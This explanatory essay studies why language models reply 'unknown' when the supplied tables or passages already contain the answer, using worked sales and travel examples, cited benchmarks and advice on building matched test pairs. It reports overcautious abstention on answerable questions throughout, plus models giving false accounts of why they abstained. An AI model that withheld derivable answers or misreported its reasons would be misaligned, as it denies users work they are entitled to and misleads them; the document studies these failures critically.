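# Unjustified "Unknown" Answers from Language Models When the Supplied Evidence Contains the Answer

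## The failure and the terms needed to describe it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People often give a model a document, such as a financial table, a contract or a few pages fetched by a search engine, and ask a question about it. The material supplied with the question is the *evidence*. An *unjustified "unknown"* is a reply such as "unknown", "cannot be determined" or "not enough information" when the evidence is enough to answer the question. Researchers have studied this error less than the opposite one, in which a model answers although the information is missing. The two errors need to be considered together because much of what reduces one increases the other.

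### A worked example

Suppose a company supplies a model with this table of sales.

| Region | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 150 |
| South | 80 | 90 |

Someone asks by what percentage the two regions' combined sales grew, and the model replies that the table does not state this. Taken literally, the reply is true. No cell holds a growth rate, or even a combined total. But the answer is only a few sums away:

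- combined sales in the first year: 120 + 80 = 200
- combined sales in the second year: 150 + 90 = 240
- the rise: 240 − 200 = 40
- growth: 40 ÷ 200 = 0.20, or 20%

This chain of steps from stated facts to the answer is the *derivation*. It needs only school arithmetic and the ordinary meaning of "combined" and "grew". A question is *answerable* when its answer follows from the evidence by permitted steps. The *evidence scope* determines which steps are permitted. The model may be allowed to use only stated facts, or also what follows from them, common definitions and everyday knowledge. If a person tells the model to report only figures that appear in the table, "unknown" is the right reply to the growth question, though few people who ask that question would want this restriction.

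Now suppose the question is how much profit the two regions made in the second year. Profit is sales minus costs, and the table has no costs. Two companies could have these same four sales figures while one made money and the other lost it, so profit can't be calculated from the table. Here "the table does not give enough information" is correct, and we call it a *justified "unknown"*. The growth question and the profit question both ask for a number that no cell contains, so a model that only looks for the requested number will treat them the same way. To tell them apart, it has to try to derive each answer and check whether a figure it needs is missing.

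### The possible outcomes

For an answerable question there are three possible outcomes, and for a question that the evidence leaves open there are two.

| | The model gives a definite answer | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Growth (answerable) | Correct answer: "20%". Wrong answer: "18.75%" | Unjustified "unknown" |
| Profit (not settled by the table) | Missed "unknown": "Profit was 40" | Justified "unknown" |

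The wrong answer in the table, 18.75%, comes from averaging North's 25% growth and South's 12.5% without accounting for North's larger size. Ordinary accuracy scores count this error and an unjustified "unknown" as the same kind of failure, because neither answer is the correct 20%. The two call for different fixes, since a model that averaged the rates needs better arithmetic, while a model that abstained may already be able to do the calculation.

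*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, sorts responses into the same five cells, and most of the rates that researchers report are ratios of counts in those cells. Terms vary a good deal between papers. Other papers call over-abstention over-refusal or over-conservativeness, and some of these labels also cover a different problem, needless refusals of harmless requests.

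### What counts as abstention

Wen and colleagues define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treat it as a spectrum. A flat "I don't know" is at one end. Partial abstention, such as when a model replies that it cannot answer but then offers a guess, is further along. They exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question, which they class as failures to follow instructions. On the sales table, a reply that reports only North's growth would be one of these failures.

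*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of tests, defines abstention more broadly, as any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that adds caveats or answers only part of the question. A model that writes "the table gives no growth rate, but the totals suggest about 20%" has abstained under a broad definition but answered correctly under a narrow one. Two teams using different definitions could therefore report different results from identical transcripts.

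For this problem, abstention is best defined more narrowly, as any reply in which a model declines to answer for lack of information or certainty. This definition excludes two other kinds of non-answer.

One is refusal on safety grounds. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may have all the information it needs, but it withholds the answer because someone could use it to do harm. Wen and colleagues separate this case by naming three grounds for abstention: the query (ambiguous or with insufficient context), the model's knowledge, and human values. Kirichenko and colleagues also distinguish their subject from refusals over policy, safety or copyright. The sales question is not dangerous, so a model that declines to answer it has misjudged the evidence.

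The other is ignorance of a fact when the prompt contains no evidence. If someone asks for the sales of an obscure company and supplies no table, "I don't know" honestly reflects the limits of the model's memory. Part of the literature studies whether models can identify questions they cannot answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced the SelfAware collection, which contains 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. Once the table is in the prompt, the limits of the model's memory no longer justify "I don't know", because the prompt contains the information needed to answer.

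These kinds of abstention have different reasons, but they may be less separate inside a model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differ only in the feature that should trigger abstention. Removing the year from a question about a film with several versions makes it ambiguous; replacing a real novel with an invented one takes the question beyond the model's knowledge; replacing a harmless task with a harmful one raises a safety concern. For each of these three grounds, they took 64 pairs, averaged the model's internal activations separately for the questions with and without the trigger, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model processed new questions. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, adding a direction at some of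 the middle layers made the model abstain more on questions it should have answered, and a direction computed for one ground also shifted abstention on the others.

The main experiments used one small model and questions without tables or passages, so they provide only indirect evidence about unjustified "unknown" answers. Still, the result gives some reason to suspect that training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often might also make it more reluctant to answer questions about a sales table.

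### Why builders ask for abstention

Many systems in which this failure matters use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search component fetches documents and passes them to the model as evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of a hundred words each. For every question, a retriever picked the few chunks that matched it best, and a language model wrote an answer with those chunks in view. A model's own memory is hard to update or inspect, and it leads the model to invent things, whereas an operator can replace a library of documents at any time. The model composed its answers freely instead of copying them, which Lewis and colleagues counted as an advantage because a document that contains only clues can still contribute to a correct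 answer. The original design therefore allowed for an answer like 20%, which no document states.

The weak point is the search, which can return the wrong documents. A model may then fall back on memory or make something up, and the user sees a fluent answer that seems to rest on sources. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a model to judge whether the supplied text was enough to answer each question. The text was insufficient for 55.4% of a sample from MuSiQue, a test whose questions require facts from several passages. Ideally, they write, a model answers correctly when the context is sufficient and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports a set-up in which GPT-4o-mini declined to answer only 12.66% of the time when given documents that did not help.

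Anyone running such a system has good reason to tell the model to abstain when the documents are insufficient. But the model has to judge whether they are, and it can wrongly answer when they are insufficient or wrongly abstain when they are sufficient. Joren and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the context was sufficient but tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when it was not. The smaller Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often abstained or invented answers even with sufficient context. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so this difference between larger and smaller models is a poor guide to current ones.

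*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when every retrieved document was irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly from memory. The documents did not contain the answers, so whether refusing was a mistake depends on the evidence scope. If the model was told to use only the documents, refusing was correct.

### How research came to concentrate on the opposite error

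Early reading tests gave systems no reason to abstain. In the first version of SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, every question had its answer in the paragraph, so a system could score well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question. To prevent this, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid people to write 53,775 unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0, each on the paragraph's topic and with a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and, soon after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A system asked for the name of the treaty might wrongly give the Act, because the paragraph never names the treaty.

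The new questions were hard for the systems of the time. On a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, the best system reached 66.3 and people reached 89.5. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9, because nearly half the test questions had no answer.

Two features of SQuAD 2.0 matter for the reverse problem. Its answers are stretches of text copied from the paragraph, so a system built for the format can only copy or abstain. Given the sales table, such a system could not produce "20%", and its best option would be to abstain. The answer key also contained some errors. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7% had an answer. On those questions, the key marks an unjustified "unknown" as correct and the true answer as wrong.

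Later work mostly had the same focus. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports that studies since then have consistently found that models answer confidently without sufficient evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, with questions such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet has prescribed a dose per kilogram and the owner has not mentioned the dog's weight. They found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstentions by an average of 24%. They also found that most of the models' abstentions were justified, so they concentrated on cases where models should have abstained but didn't. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

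In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic problems whose premises determine the answer, and found that models often chose it. They criticise earlier research for treating an "unknown" answer as evidence that the model recognised its limits.

### What an unjustified "unknown" costs

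The most obvious harm is that the user does not get the answer. A manager who is told that the growth rate is not in the table may order another report, or leave the figure out of a decision that depended on it. When a program sends a model thousands of documents and collects the replies, the result may be a column of blanks that looks like missing data.

An unjustified "unknown" is also harder to catch than a wrong number. Anyone who doubts 18.75% can redo the calculation and find the error. An abstention gives no figure to test, so the only way to check it is to attempt the derivation, which is the work the user wanted the model to do. The user can do this in seconds for a four-cell table, but would have to read through a long contract.

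Users have little reason to check an "Unknown" answer, because it looks careful. Asking the model why it abstained is also unreliable. When Ling and colleagues asked models whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the question was objectively unanswerable, their answers attributed the abstention to the question in 94.6% to 100% of cases. With the "Unknown" choice removed, the models answered about 66% of the same questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That margin is modest, so many of the questions may have been beyond the models' ability. The explanation was still false, because the premises determined the answer to every question.

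Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which hedges like "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in a system and made them less willing to accept its answers. "The table does not state this" is an unhedged, confident claim about the table, and a reader may well take it as one.

Developers' guidance discourages needless abstention. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and they list the failure to provide useful information among its direct downsides. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, a model that answered "probably 20%" to the growth question would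 do better than one that abstained, and a model that stated 18.75% without hedging would do worst.

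## Deciding whether the evidence answers the question

To count or fix unjustified "unknown" answers, one must first decide which questions the evidence answers. The most reliable way is to write out the derivation and check where each premise comes from.

### The derivation test

Suppose a delivery note records that a van left the depot at 9:40, arrived at 11:10 and covered 120 km, and someone asks whether the van ever went faster than 70 km/h. The answer is yes, although "unknown" looks careful because the note contains no speeds. The trip took an hour and a half, so the van averaged 120 ÷ 1.5 = 80 km/h, which is impossible if it never exceeded 70.

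The next step is to mark each premise as stated in the evidence, true by definition, everyday knowledge, or merely assumed.

| Premise | Mark |
|---|---|
| The van left at 9:40, arrived at 11:10 and covered 120 km | Stated |
| Average speed is distance divided by time | Definitional |
| Both times fall on the same day | Everyday knowledge |

The question is answerable because none of these premises is assumed. However, a reader cannot tell from the note whether the van ever exceeded 90 km/h. "No" would follow if the driver kept a steady speed, but that is an assumption because nothing in the note supports it.

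Describing two situations that both fit the evidence but have different answers confirms that "unknown" is justified. Failing to find a derivation does not, because one may still exist. If a note shows that a driver covered 120 km in 90 minutes, it does not settle whether the driver ever exceeded 90 km/h. The driver may have held a steady 80 km/h, or may have stopped for 20 minutes and averaged more than 100 km/h for the other 70. The note does establish that the driver exceeded 70 km/h, because every trip that fits it must exceed that speed at some point.

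If the evidence scope covers only stated facts, the model may not use the definition of average speed, and "unknown" is right for both questions. Whatever the scope, the test treats the evidence as correct, because no question would be answerable if "the driver wrote down the right times" counted as an assumption.

Researchers set the scope differently, often in a single line of a prompt. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), the model that judges sufficiency may accept a set of documents only if they contain "enough explicit evidence" for an answer. The prompt in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) lets the judge use world knowledge for "ordinary inference", such as working out a date from a fact that implies it. A judge could reject the 70 km/h question under the first wording and accept it under the second.

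Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, automate a version of the derivation test for systems that search Wikipedia. A language model, given only the question, splits it into requirements. To find out which of two films came out first, for example, the system needs both release dates and a comparison. It searches for each date separately, and whenever it has all the facts that a step needs, it adds the result to its set of facts. The evidence is sufficient if the answer is in the completed set, which logicians call the *Horn closure*. If one date is missing, the system can't make the comparison, even if the passages mention both films and look relevant. Because the system computes the comparison itself, it does not report a gap merely because no passage states which film came out first.

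To test the system, Zhang and Sun paired answerable questions with copies for which they had removed the decisive passages from the collection. When the system abstained on a copy, it named the deleted fact in 87.6% of the cases that allowed a check, compared with 48.2% when a requirement was picked at random. It is useful to require any "unknown" to name what is missing, since a reader can check that against the evidence. The system was also very cautious. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the question sets, it answered 8.2% of the copies but only 44.3% of the intact questions. Some of its abstentions on intact questions were right, because the search had not found the necessary passage. The method's guarantee holds only if the search finds the right passages, the model splits the question correctly, and the system matches each passage to the right requirement.

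### Three standards for labelling questions

Few researchers write out a derivation for each of thousands of questions. They usually apply one of three simpler standards.

One criterion is that the correct answer must appear in the text. A program can check this with a string search, but it would label the growth question about the sales table unanswerable because no cell contains "20%". It would also accept texts that contain the right words for an unrelated reason.

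A stricter standard is *entailment*, which requires that a given answer be true if the text is true. An answer calculated from the text can meet it. But applying this standard requires knowing the answer in advance, and if the answer key is wrong, the label may be wrong too.

Joren and colleagues proposed a standard that needs no answer key. A question has *sufficient context* if a plausible answer exists given the information supplied with it. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. The answer need not be true, because the context may be mistaken. Elsewhere they describe sufficient context as enough for a "definitive" answer, which is a stricter requirement. The stricter version is the better guide for judging an "unknown", since a guess can also be of the right kind.

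Their examples show where they draw the line:

- "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to conclude that Bob was. It becomes enough if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there.
- Someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This is sufficient, because the context gives an answer for each Mia the user could mean.
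- "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If Ali also took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it does, because no train runs from Texas to France.

The premise about the train is everyday knowledge, and Joren and colleagues accept it because it makes the answer "almost certain", so they ask for practical certainty rather than proof.

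They also built an automatic rater, a model that applies the definition. Its instructions, which are close to the derivation test, are to list the questions that lead to a verdict, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic, answer them one by one, and then give a label. In the prompt's worked example, the question is when the publisher of a railway safety booklet ceased to exist. According to the text, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which "operated from 1963 to 2001", so the answer is 2001, although no sentence states that the Board ceased to exist.

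People labelled 115 questions by the same definition, and Joren and colleagues compared several methods with those labels.

| Standard | Method | Needs the answer in advance | Accuracy | Share of sufficient contexts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer appears in the text | String search | Yes | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| The text entails a given answer | Small entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 72.6% |
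| Some plausible answer is derivable | Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% |

The last column matters most for unjustified "unknown" answers. A team that used string search or the entailment model would have labelled about a quarter of the sufficient contexts insufficient, then counted any abstention on them as correct. However, the comparison favours the sufficiency standard because the human labels follow its definition and Gemini 1.5 Pro was a far stronger model than the entailment checker. Part of the gap may therefore come from the models.

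A high score on 115 items also doesn't mean the labelling problem is solved. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave the same prompt to a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna, using pairs of closely matched items in which only one item had sufficient evidence. An insufficient item might ask when the director of the film *Parasite* was born and supply two passages, one naming the director and one about an award the film won in 2019. Both are relevant, but neither gives a birth year. The model scored 0.784 on average, where 1 means it always rated the sufficient item higher and 0.5 is chance. In 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, it gave both items the same label, so it mislabelled one of them.

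### Responses split by sufficiency

Once each question has a label, researchers can sort a model's abstentions into justified and unjustified. Joren and colleagues did this with models from 2024. The table gives their results on the human-labelled questions, about 63 of which had sufficient context.

| Model | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong answer | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong answer |
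|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The first column of figures is the false-unknown rate, which is low. There were so few questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1.6% is one abstention and Claude's 11.1% is seven. Claude abstained most often on sufficient contexts and also gave the fewest wrong answers there, so counting only wrong answers would have made it look the best of the five by a wide margin. The questions came from general-knowledge collections, so these rates are weak evidence about tables that require calculation.

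The models also correctly answered 8% to 23% of the questions with insufficient evidence. On three larger datasets, where the automatic rater supplied the labels, they answered 35% to 62% correctly. Some of those answers came from memory, some from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some from mistakes by the rater.

Smaller models make both errors more often. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models with at most 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models refused between 0.3% and 29.7% of the sufficient questions and answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient ones. Qwen3-14B refused 27.0% of the sufficient questions but answered 40.7% of the insufficient ones, so general caution can't explain its refusals. The researchers allowed only 24 tokens (a few words) for each answer, which left the models almost no room to reason.

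### Long derivations that look like missing information

Joren and colleagues note that most benchmarks require models to combine facts over up to four steps, or "hops". This is a fair description of benchmarks, but it would be an arbitrary limit on what counts as answerable. Adding twelve figures takes eleven additions, and the total follows from the figures as surely as the sum of two figures does.

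In at least one case, the rater seems to have treated a long derivation as missing information. Joren and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly although the rater had labelled the context insufficient. One asked how many cyclists had won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. Answering it required cross-referencing lists of events with lists of winners, year by year, and they filed the question under "too many hops". If the lists are complete, the context contains everything needed to count the cyclists. A model that replied "unknown" would then have made the error the label is meant to reveal, and a scorer who trusted the label would have marked the reply as correct.

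The rater misapplied the definition here, since its instructions mention arithmetic. Joren and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which the rater correctly labeled the information as present but the answering model failed to combine it. Still, sufficiency labels are least trustworthy on long calculations, where unjustified "unknown" answers are also hardest to spot. Writing the derivation by hand or computing the answer with a program is worthwhile for those questions.

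### The three-way rule

Logic gives an exact version of the test for statements. Let S be the premises and H the statement in question. S *entails* H, written S ⊨ H, if H is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Then:

- H is true if S ⊨ H
- H is false if S ⊨ not-H
- H is unknown if S entails neither

The third line is the two-situations check from the van example. It applies when H is true in one situation that fits the premises and false in another that fits them. Likewise, a question that asks for a value is answerable if S entails "the answer is v" for some value v.

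Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, use this rule to separate genuine unknowns from what they call epistemic ones, where a model replies "unknown" although the premises settle the answer. They tested two models on 204 logic puzzles from the FOLIO dataset, with each puzzle written as formulas. GPT-5.2 replied "unknown" to 41.5% of the statements that the premises proved or refuted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 72.6%. The models had to give only a label, without first writing out their reasoning, which probably raised both figures. Huang and colleagues warn against treating the figures as the models' best performance.

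Answer keys can also contain unjustified "unknown" labels. *ProofWriter* (2020) introduced a widely used dataset of short English facts and rules, with statements to label true, false or unknown. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, had GPT-4 translate 600 of these problems into code for a theorem prover. They found six labelled "unknown" in the answer key even though the premises prove the statement true or false. These are only 1% of the problems, but on them a model is marked correct for answering "unknown" and wrong for giving the answer the premises prove.

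### When a missing entry means "no"

The three-way rule treats a statement as unknown when nothing proves or refutes it, but people often read documents differently. A traveller who sees no 14:00 train in a railway timetable concludes that there isn't one, but could not conclude this from a newspaper article about the railway that doesn't mention a 14:00 train. Logicians call the traveller's reading of the timetable *closed-world* and the cautious reading of the article *open-world*. The two readings give different answer keys for the same text. *Selection-Inference* (2022) explains that the closed-world version of ProofWriter counts a statement as false if it cannot be proved, while the open-world version counts it as unknown if it can be neither proved nor disproved.

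Many real records are complete for some kinds of fact and incomplete for others. A company may log every deployment approval but only some test results, so a missing approval means "not approved", while a missing test result leaves the result unknown. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models can follow rules about what a missing fact means. It presented 320 small scenarios, each under three instructions: missing facts are unknown, missing facts are false, or missing facts are false only for the kinds of fact that the prompt lists as complete.

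The models had the most trouble with the mixed instruction. When the correct answer was "false" because the prompt listed the relevant kind of fact as complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 62% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 was right 57% of the time. Both were always right when the correct answer was "unknown". Belardinelli and colleagues report that the models often answered "unknown" even though the prompt had told them to treat missing facts as false. When the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, these two asked for more information in more than a fifth of the cases where the record already justified a denial. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly everything correctly, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain the errors.

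### Totals, counts and "were there any" questions

Writers usually don't state whether a list is complete, so the reader has to work it out. Suppose someone asks for a company's total sales and the table lists two regions, with sales of 150 and 90. The sum, 240, is the company's total only if there are no other regions. A title such as "Sales in all regions" would state that premise. Without it, the reader has to assume the premise, and a careful answer is that the listed regions sold 240 and the table does not show whether there are others.

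Incomplete evidence can still answer many questions. If sales in the listed regions already exceed 200, then the company sold more than 200, because sales in any other region can only add to the total. Similarly, a partial list gives a minimum count. One example is enough to answer "were there any?" with yes, but answering no requires a complete list.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states that a "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete and its scope contains the scope of the question. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, across all tracks, had a certain phrase in its title, and the evidence is a list of titles without the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown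 if the titles are the complete index of the main track, because that index leaves out the other tracks.

Min and colleagues tested three families of models and found that the most common error was a premature "no". The models often recognised a complete source when the text only hinted at completeness, but they also treated sources that were only implicitly partial as complete. Changing the prompt shifted errors between saying "no" too readily and not readily enough, without reliably removing them. The main pattern in ClosureBench is the opposite, perhaps because Belardinelli and colleagues stated the completeness rule outright, while Min and colleagues often left the model to infer it. Telling a model to say "no" more or less readily would help on one of these tests and hurt on the other.

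### Ratios, forecasts and ambiguous terms

A table may contain the figures needed to calculate a standard ratio without naming the ratio. If current assets are 300 and current liabilities are 200, the current ratio is 1.5, because accountants define it as current assets divided by current liabilities. Joren and colleagues allow that a context may be insufficient if the question requires specialised knowledge that the context lacks, so a strict rater could call this table insufficient. That would be a mistake when evaluating a financial assistant, since its users expect it to know the formula.

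Some ratios have several accepted definitions. For example, if a company makes a profit of 30 and its equity rises from 200 to 240 over the year, its return on equity is 12.5% using year-end equity and 13.6% using average equity. No figure is missing, so "unknown" is still unjustified. The right response gives a figure and states the definition used.

The same approach works for ambiguous words. Suppose one shop's sales rose from 120 to 150 and another's from 80 to 104, and someone asks which grew more. The first grew more in money (30 against 24), and the second grew more in percentage terms (30% against 25%). The model can derive an answer for each reading, so it can give both. If the same shop had grown more on both readings, the ambiguity would not matter. The approach fails when there are too many readings to list. For example, Joren and colleagues count the evidence as insufficient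 for a question about "the spouse of a cast member" of a film with a large cast.

Forecasts need a premise about the future. Sales of 100, 110 and 121 in three successive years show annual growth of 10%, but they do not determine sales in the fourth year. A model asked "What will sales be next year?" should therefore answer "unknown", perhaps with an estimate labeled as one. If the question is "What will sales be if growth continues at the same rate?", the model can answer 133.1, because the user has supplied the missing premise.

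### Implied statements and disguised guesses

The hardest boundary to draw is between everyday knowledge and assumption, because writers leave so much unsaid. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) separates explicit entailment, which follows from the wording, from implied entailment, which also requires something more, such as world knowledge or an understanding of conversation. In one example, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag, and Alex curses himself for forgetting and says he needs to buy one. It is explicit that Alex needs to buy a bag, and implied that the store does not give out free ones.

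Models trained on older entailment datasets often miss implied entailments. Havaldar and colleagues trained a language model on each of four such datasets. The one trained on SNLI, a standard dataset, recognised 94% of explicit entailments but only 50% of implied ones. A team that used such a model to label questions would mark many implied answers as missing.

However, some implied statements would fail a strict derivation test. "The store does not provide free bags" is a good reading of the scene, but it is not certain, because the story is also consistent with a store that gives away thin paper bags and sells sturdier ones. Whether a model should rely on this reading depends on the purpose. A reader of fiction would want it to, but a lawyer checking a witness statement would not.

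People and models also disagree about how much to infer from a text. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, asked two models from 2024 and a group of human readers what follows from 30 short texts. The models were more cautious than the readers about social situations but less cautious about shorter, factual texts. The finding is tentative because it rests on two models and 30 texts, but it suggests that labellers should agree in writing on which everyday premises to accept for each kind of document.

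Without such an agreement, readers can mistake a guess for a derivation. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) describes a taxi fare table in which the rest-day fare for 17:00 to 20:00 is blank. Language models filled in 7 yuan, the weekday fare, and the study counts this as a success because the company's rules apply the weekday rate to blank cells. The answer is a sound derivation if the evidence includes that rule. Otherwise, the blank could equally mean that no taxis run during those hours or that nobody has set the fare, and the models correctly assumed that the weekday rate applied but could not have derived it from the evidence.

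## Building test questions that reveal the failure

A program that replies "unknown" to everything gets full marks on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) used this program as a baseline in tests of models on questions about images and documents. It scored 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones. On a test made up only of answerable questions, a model does best by always answering, because a guess is sometimes right and abstaining never is. A second baseline, which never abstained, got 66.7% of the answerable document questions right and none of the unanswerable ones.

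Some real models behave much like the first baseline. On *VisionTrap* (2025), a test with pictures, the open model LLaVA marked 96.7% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, but also 97.2% of the answerable ones. Gemini Flash marked only 60% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, along with 15% of the answerable ones. LLaVA would look like the better model from the scores on unanswerable questions alone, and some papers still report only those scores. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, gives the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions but not on its answerable ones.

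The obvious remedy is to mix answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* uses two sets of maths problems, each split evenly between the two kinds. A mixed test can still mislead if the two kinds look different. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical or ask about the future, while its answerable ones come from trivia and reading tests. A model could classify many of these questions by topic without checking whether there is evidence to answer them.

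### A matched pair from the sales table

A *matched pair* removes this shortcut because its two items differ only in whether one decisive fact is present. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses a similar design. The sales table from the worked example is enough to build a matched pair.

The first check is whether the model can do each step of the growth calculation when asked for it separately. If it can, weak arithmetic is an unlikely reason for an "unknown" on the full question. Some researchers go further and keep only questions that the model has already answered correctly in full. This helps in finding out what makes a model abstain, but it would bias an estimate of how often the model abstains in ordinary use, because it removes every question on which the model abstained at the start.

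Next, write the derivation, which here uses all four sales figures, and delete one of them:

| Region | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 150 |
| South | 80 | not recorded |

Combined sales grew by 20% if South sold 90 in the second year, but did not grow if it sold 50. The table allows both, so "unknown" is now the right answer to the growth question.

The deletion has to make the question unanswerable. If the table had a row of totals, a reader could still recover South's figure as 240 − 150 = 90. An invented company is also best, because a model may have learned a real company's sales in training.

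The words "not recorded" create a new shortcut, since a model could simply abstain whenever it sees a gap. A second question about the same two tables catches this:

| Question | Full table | South's second-year figure deleted |
|---|---|---|
| By what percentage did combined sales grow? | 20% | "Unknown" |
| By what percentage did North's sales grow? | 25% | 25% |

A model that abstains at every gap will get the last cell wrong.

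Deleting a single fact is a harder test than deleting everything. Kirichenko and colleagues made maths problems unanswerable by removing all the text before the final question, but the growth question would be obviously unanswerable without its table. Results from Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain much more readily when a question is obviously broken than when the evidence has a gap but otherwise looks complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence they had masked or hidden, but on only 37.6% of those where they had added a contradictory caption. With pictures, it abstained on 78.5% of the questions they had rewritten to ask for something unavailable, but on only 26.2% of those where they had masked or cropped part of the image.

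### Varying the derivation

One table can supply questions of very different lengths:

| Question | Answer | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did North sell in the second year? | 150 | 0 |
| What did the two regions sell together in the second year? | 240 | 1 |
| By how much did combined sales rise? | 40 | 3 |
| By what percentage did combined sales grow? | 20% | 4 |

If a model answers the first two questions and abstains on the others, the length of the derivation may be the problem. One way to test this is to add a line under the table that reads "Combined sales grew by 20%" and ask the last question again. A model that answers only when the line is present can find a stated answer but does not calculate one, even though it passed the arithmetic check.

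Writing these items by hand is slow, but a program can produce them in bulk. *Load-Bearing Context* describes TreeCut, a 2025 test that generates arithmetic problems from a tree of quantities, each calculated from others. Because the program builds the tree, removing one link on the path to the answer is certain to make the problem unanswerable. However, the problems are artificial and lack the footnotes and odd headings of a real financial table.

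### Checking the labels

If 5% of the items marked answerable actually aren't, a perfect model will abstain on them and appear to have a false-unknown rate of 5%. Label errors therefore have to be much rarer than the failure being measured, and a test-builder can't assume that they are.

Madhusudhan and colleagues used two models to check every question they had altered to be unanswerable. The researchers discarded a question if both models could still justify an answer, and reviewed it by hand if the models disagreed. This removed 12% of the items in one part of the test and 17% in the other. Three people then judged 200 items from each part by majority vote. Human review is useful here because the checking models came from the same family as the models under test and may make the same mistakes.

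When an answer is calculated, people need to redo the calculation. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of 7,500 questions about American companies' official filings. Two models first checked each question and answer against the source, and either could reject the pair. People then confirmed each remaining pair and recalculated all the numbers.

When checking every question would take too long, the most useful ones to check are those on which a model abstained. If it abstains on 10 of 200 supposedly answerable questions, someone can reread all ten in an afternoon and remove any whose evidence lacks a fact needed for the answer. Checking a random sample of the rest is still necessary, because questions that the model answered can also be mislabeled.

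### RefusalBench

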